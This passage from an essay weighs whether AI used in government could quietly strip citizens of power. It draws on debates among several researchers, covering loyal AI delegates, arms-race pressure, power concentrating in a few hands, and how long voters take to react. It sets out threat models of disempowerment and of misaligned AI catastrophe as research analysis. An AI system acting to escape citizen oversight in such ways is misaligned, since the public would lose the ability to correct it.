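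Kulveit replies by asking whom the government's own AI would serve. If it is loyal to the American state as an institution, people in office would approve its decisions without having much power over them. If it is loyal to the president instead, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. Davidson wonders why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purpose of protecting its people.

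This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains when AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wishes tolerably well. He accepts that the danger would go away if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson's case is most persuasive for the second kind of AI, but a ministry buying benefits software is more likely to get the first kind.

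Lavi's delegates would avoid Kulveit's dilemma by serving each citizen separately. Duvenaud argues that this wouldn't be enough, because competition can push everyone towards a result nobody wants, even if each person has a perfectly loyal AI. Two countries in an arms race might fail to agree even with honest AI diplomats, if each feared that a complicated deal would leave it weaker. Greenblatt's point about selfishness doesn't settle this, because in an arms race each side's selfish choice is to keep building. But, as with Critch's competing countries, this pressure is much weaker on a housing office than on an army.

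Other writers think delegation loses something even when it produces the right decisions. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that even an AI that correctly identified citizens' judgements couldn't guarantee that those judgements came from informed debate. Democracy is also a way for people to decide together and answer for what they decide. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota worries that people who let machines settle small matters will struggle to take back large ones. He points to Soviet citizens who found open political debate difficult in the 1980s after decades without it. The Soviet state had also punished people for debating, so the example is weak evidence that lack of practice alone would have this effect.

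Sorota prefers AI that helps people deliberate. In Taiwan, a platform called vTaiwan sorts thousands of public comments to show where people agree and where they still disagree, and leaves the recommendations to them. In Deschutes County, Oregon, AI recorded and summarised a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness so that outsiders could follow discussions that are normally private.

A loyal delegate would not hollow out a democracy in the sense used here. If the nurse changed her mind about housing, her delegate would vote differently and policy could change. She would keep much of her control while handing over the work of politics, but only if she could see how her delegate voted, overrule it and replace it with one from another supplier. Otherwise, she would be like the citizens in Asimov's "Franchise", who cannot tell whether the computer still represents them.

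### Correction, or rule by a few

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people holding extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Kulveit replies that formal power doesn't always remain real power, and that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often more like its servant. Duvenaud gives the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

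These doubts about whether leaders would stay in charge are reasonable, but the answer matters less to voters. Davidson accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to serve them, and that power could pass to owners of capital, executives and officials. Greenblatt doesn't think his view should reassure a typical person. Their claims about formal power and selfish leaders suggest that the state is less likely to end up beyond anyone's control, but a few people could still control it for their own benefit. That would look more like Crouch's post-democracy than Asimov's Machines, and reformers would at least know whom to oppose.

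Davidson proposes a way to spread power more widely. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget. Kulveit objects that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if there were no work. The investments would still be harder to take back quietly than a yearly payment, as would a share of revenue fixed in law.

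The argument that voters would respond in time would, if true, defeat the scenario outright. It depends on whether public concern grows faster than the government loses the means to reverse automation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent of voters consider automated government their most important issue, and a party needs 30 per cent before it will act. If concern doubles every two years, that takes almost ten years. If the benefits office loses a fifth of its trained staff every year, only about 11 per cent of them are left by then. If concern doubles every year instead, it takes about five years, and a third of the staff are left. A scandal like the one over England's exam grades could raise concern within a week, but nobody can count on one happening in time.

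Davidson is therefore probably right that governments can wait to see which problems appear before deciding how to solve most of them. But they can't wait as long to protect what any solution would need, such as trained staff and records that outsiders can examine. In 2026, voters gave politicians a reason to talk about AI, but hardly anyone was campaigning to keep a few hundred caseworkers practiced at their jobs.
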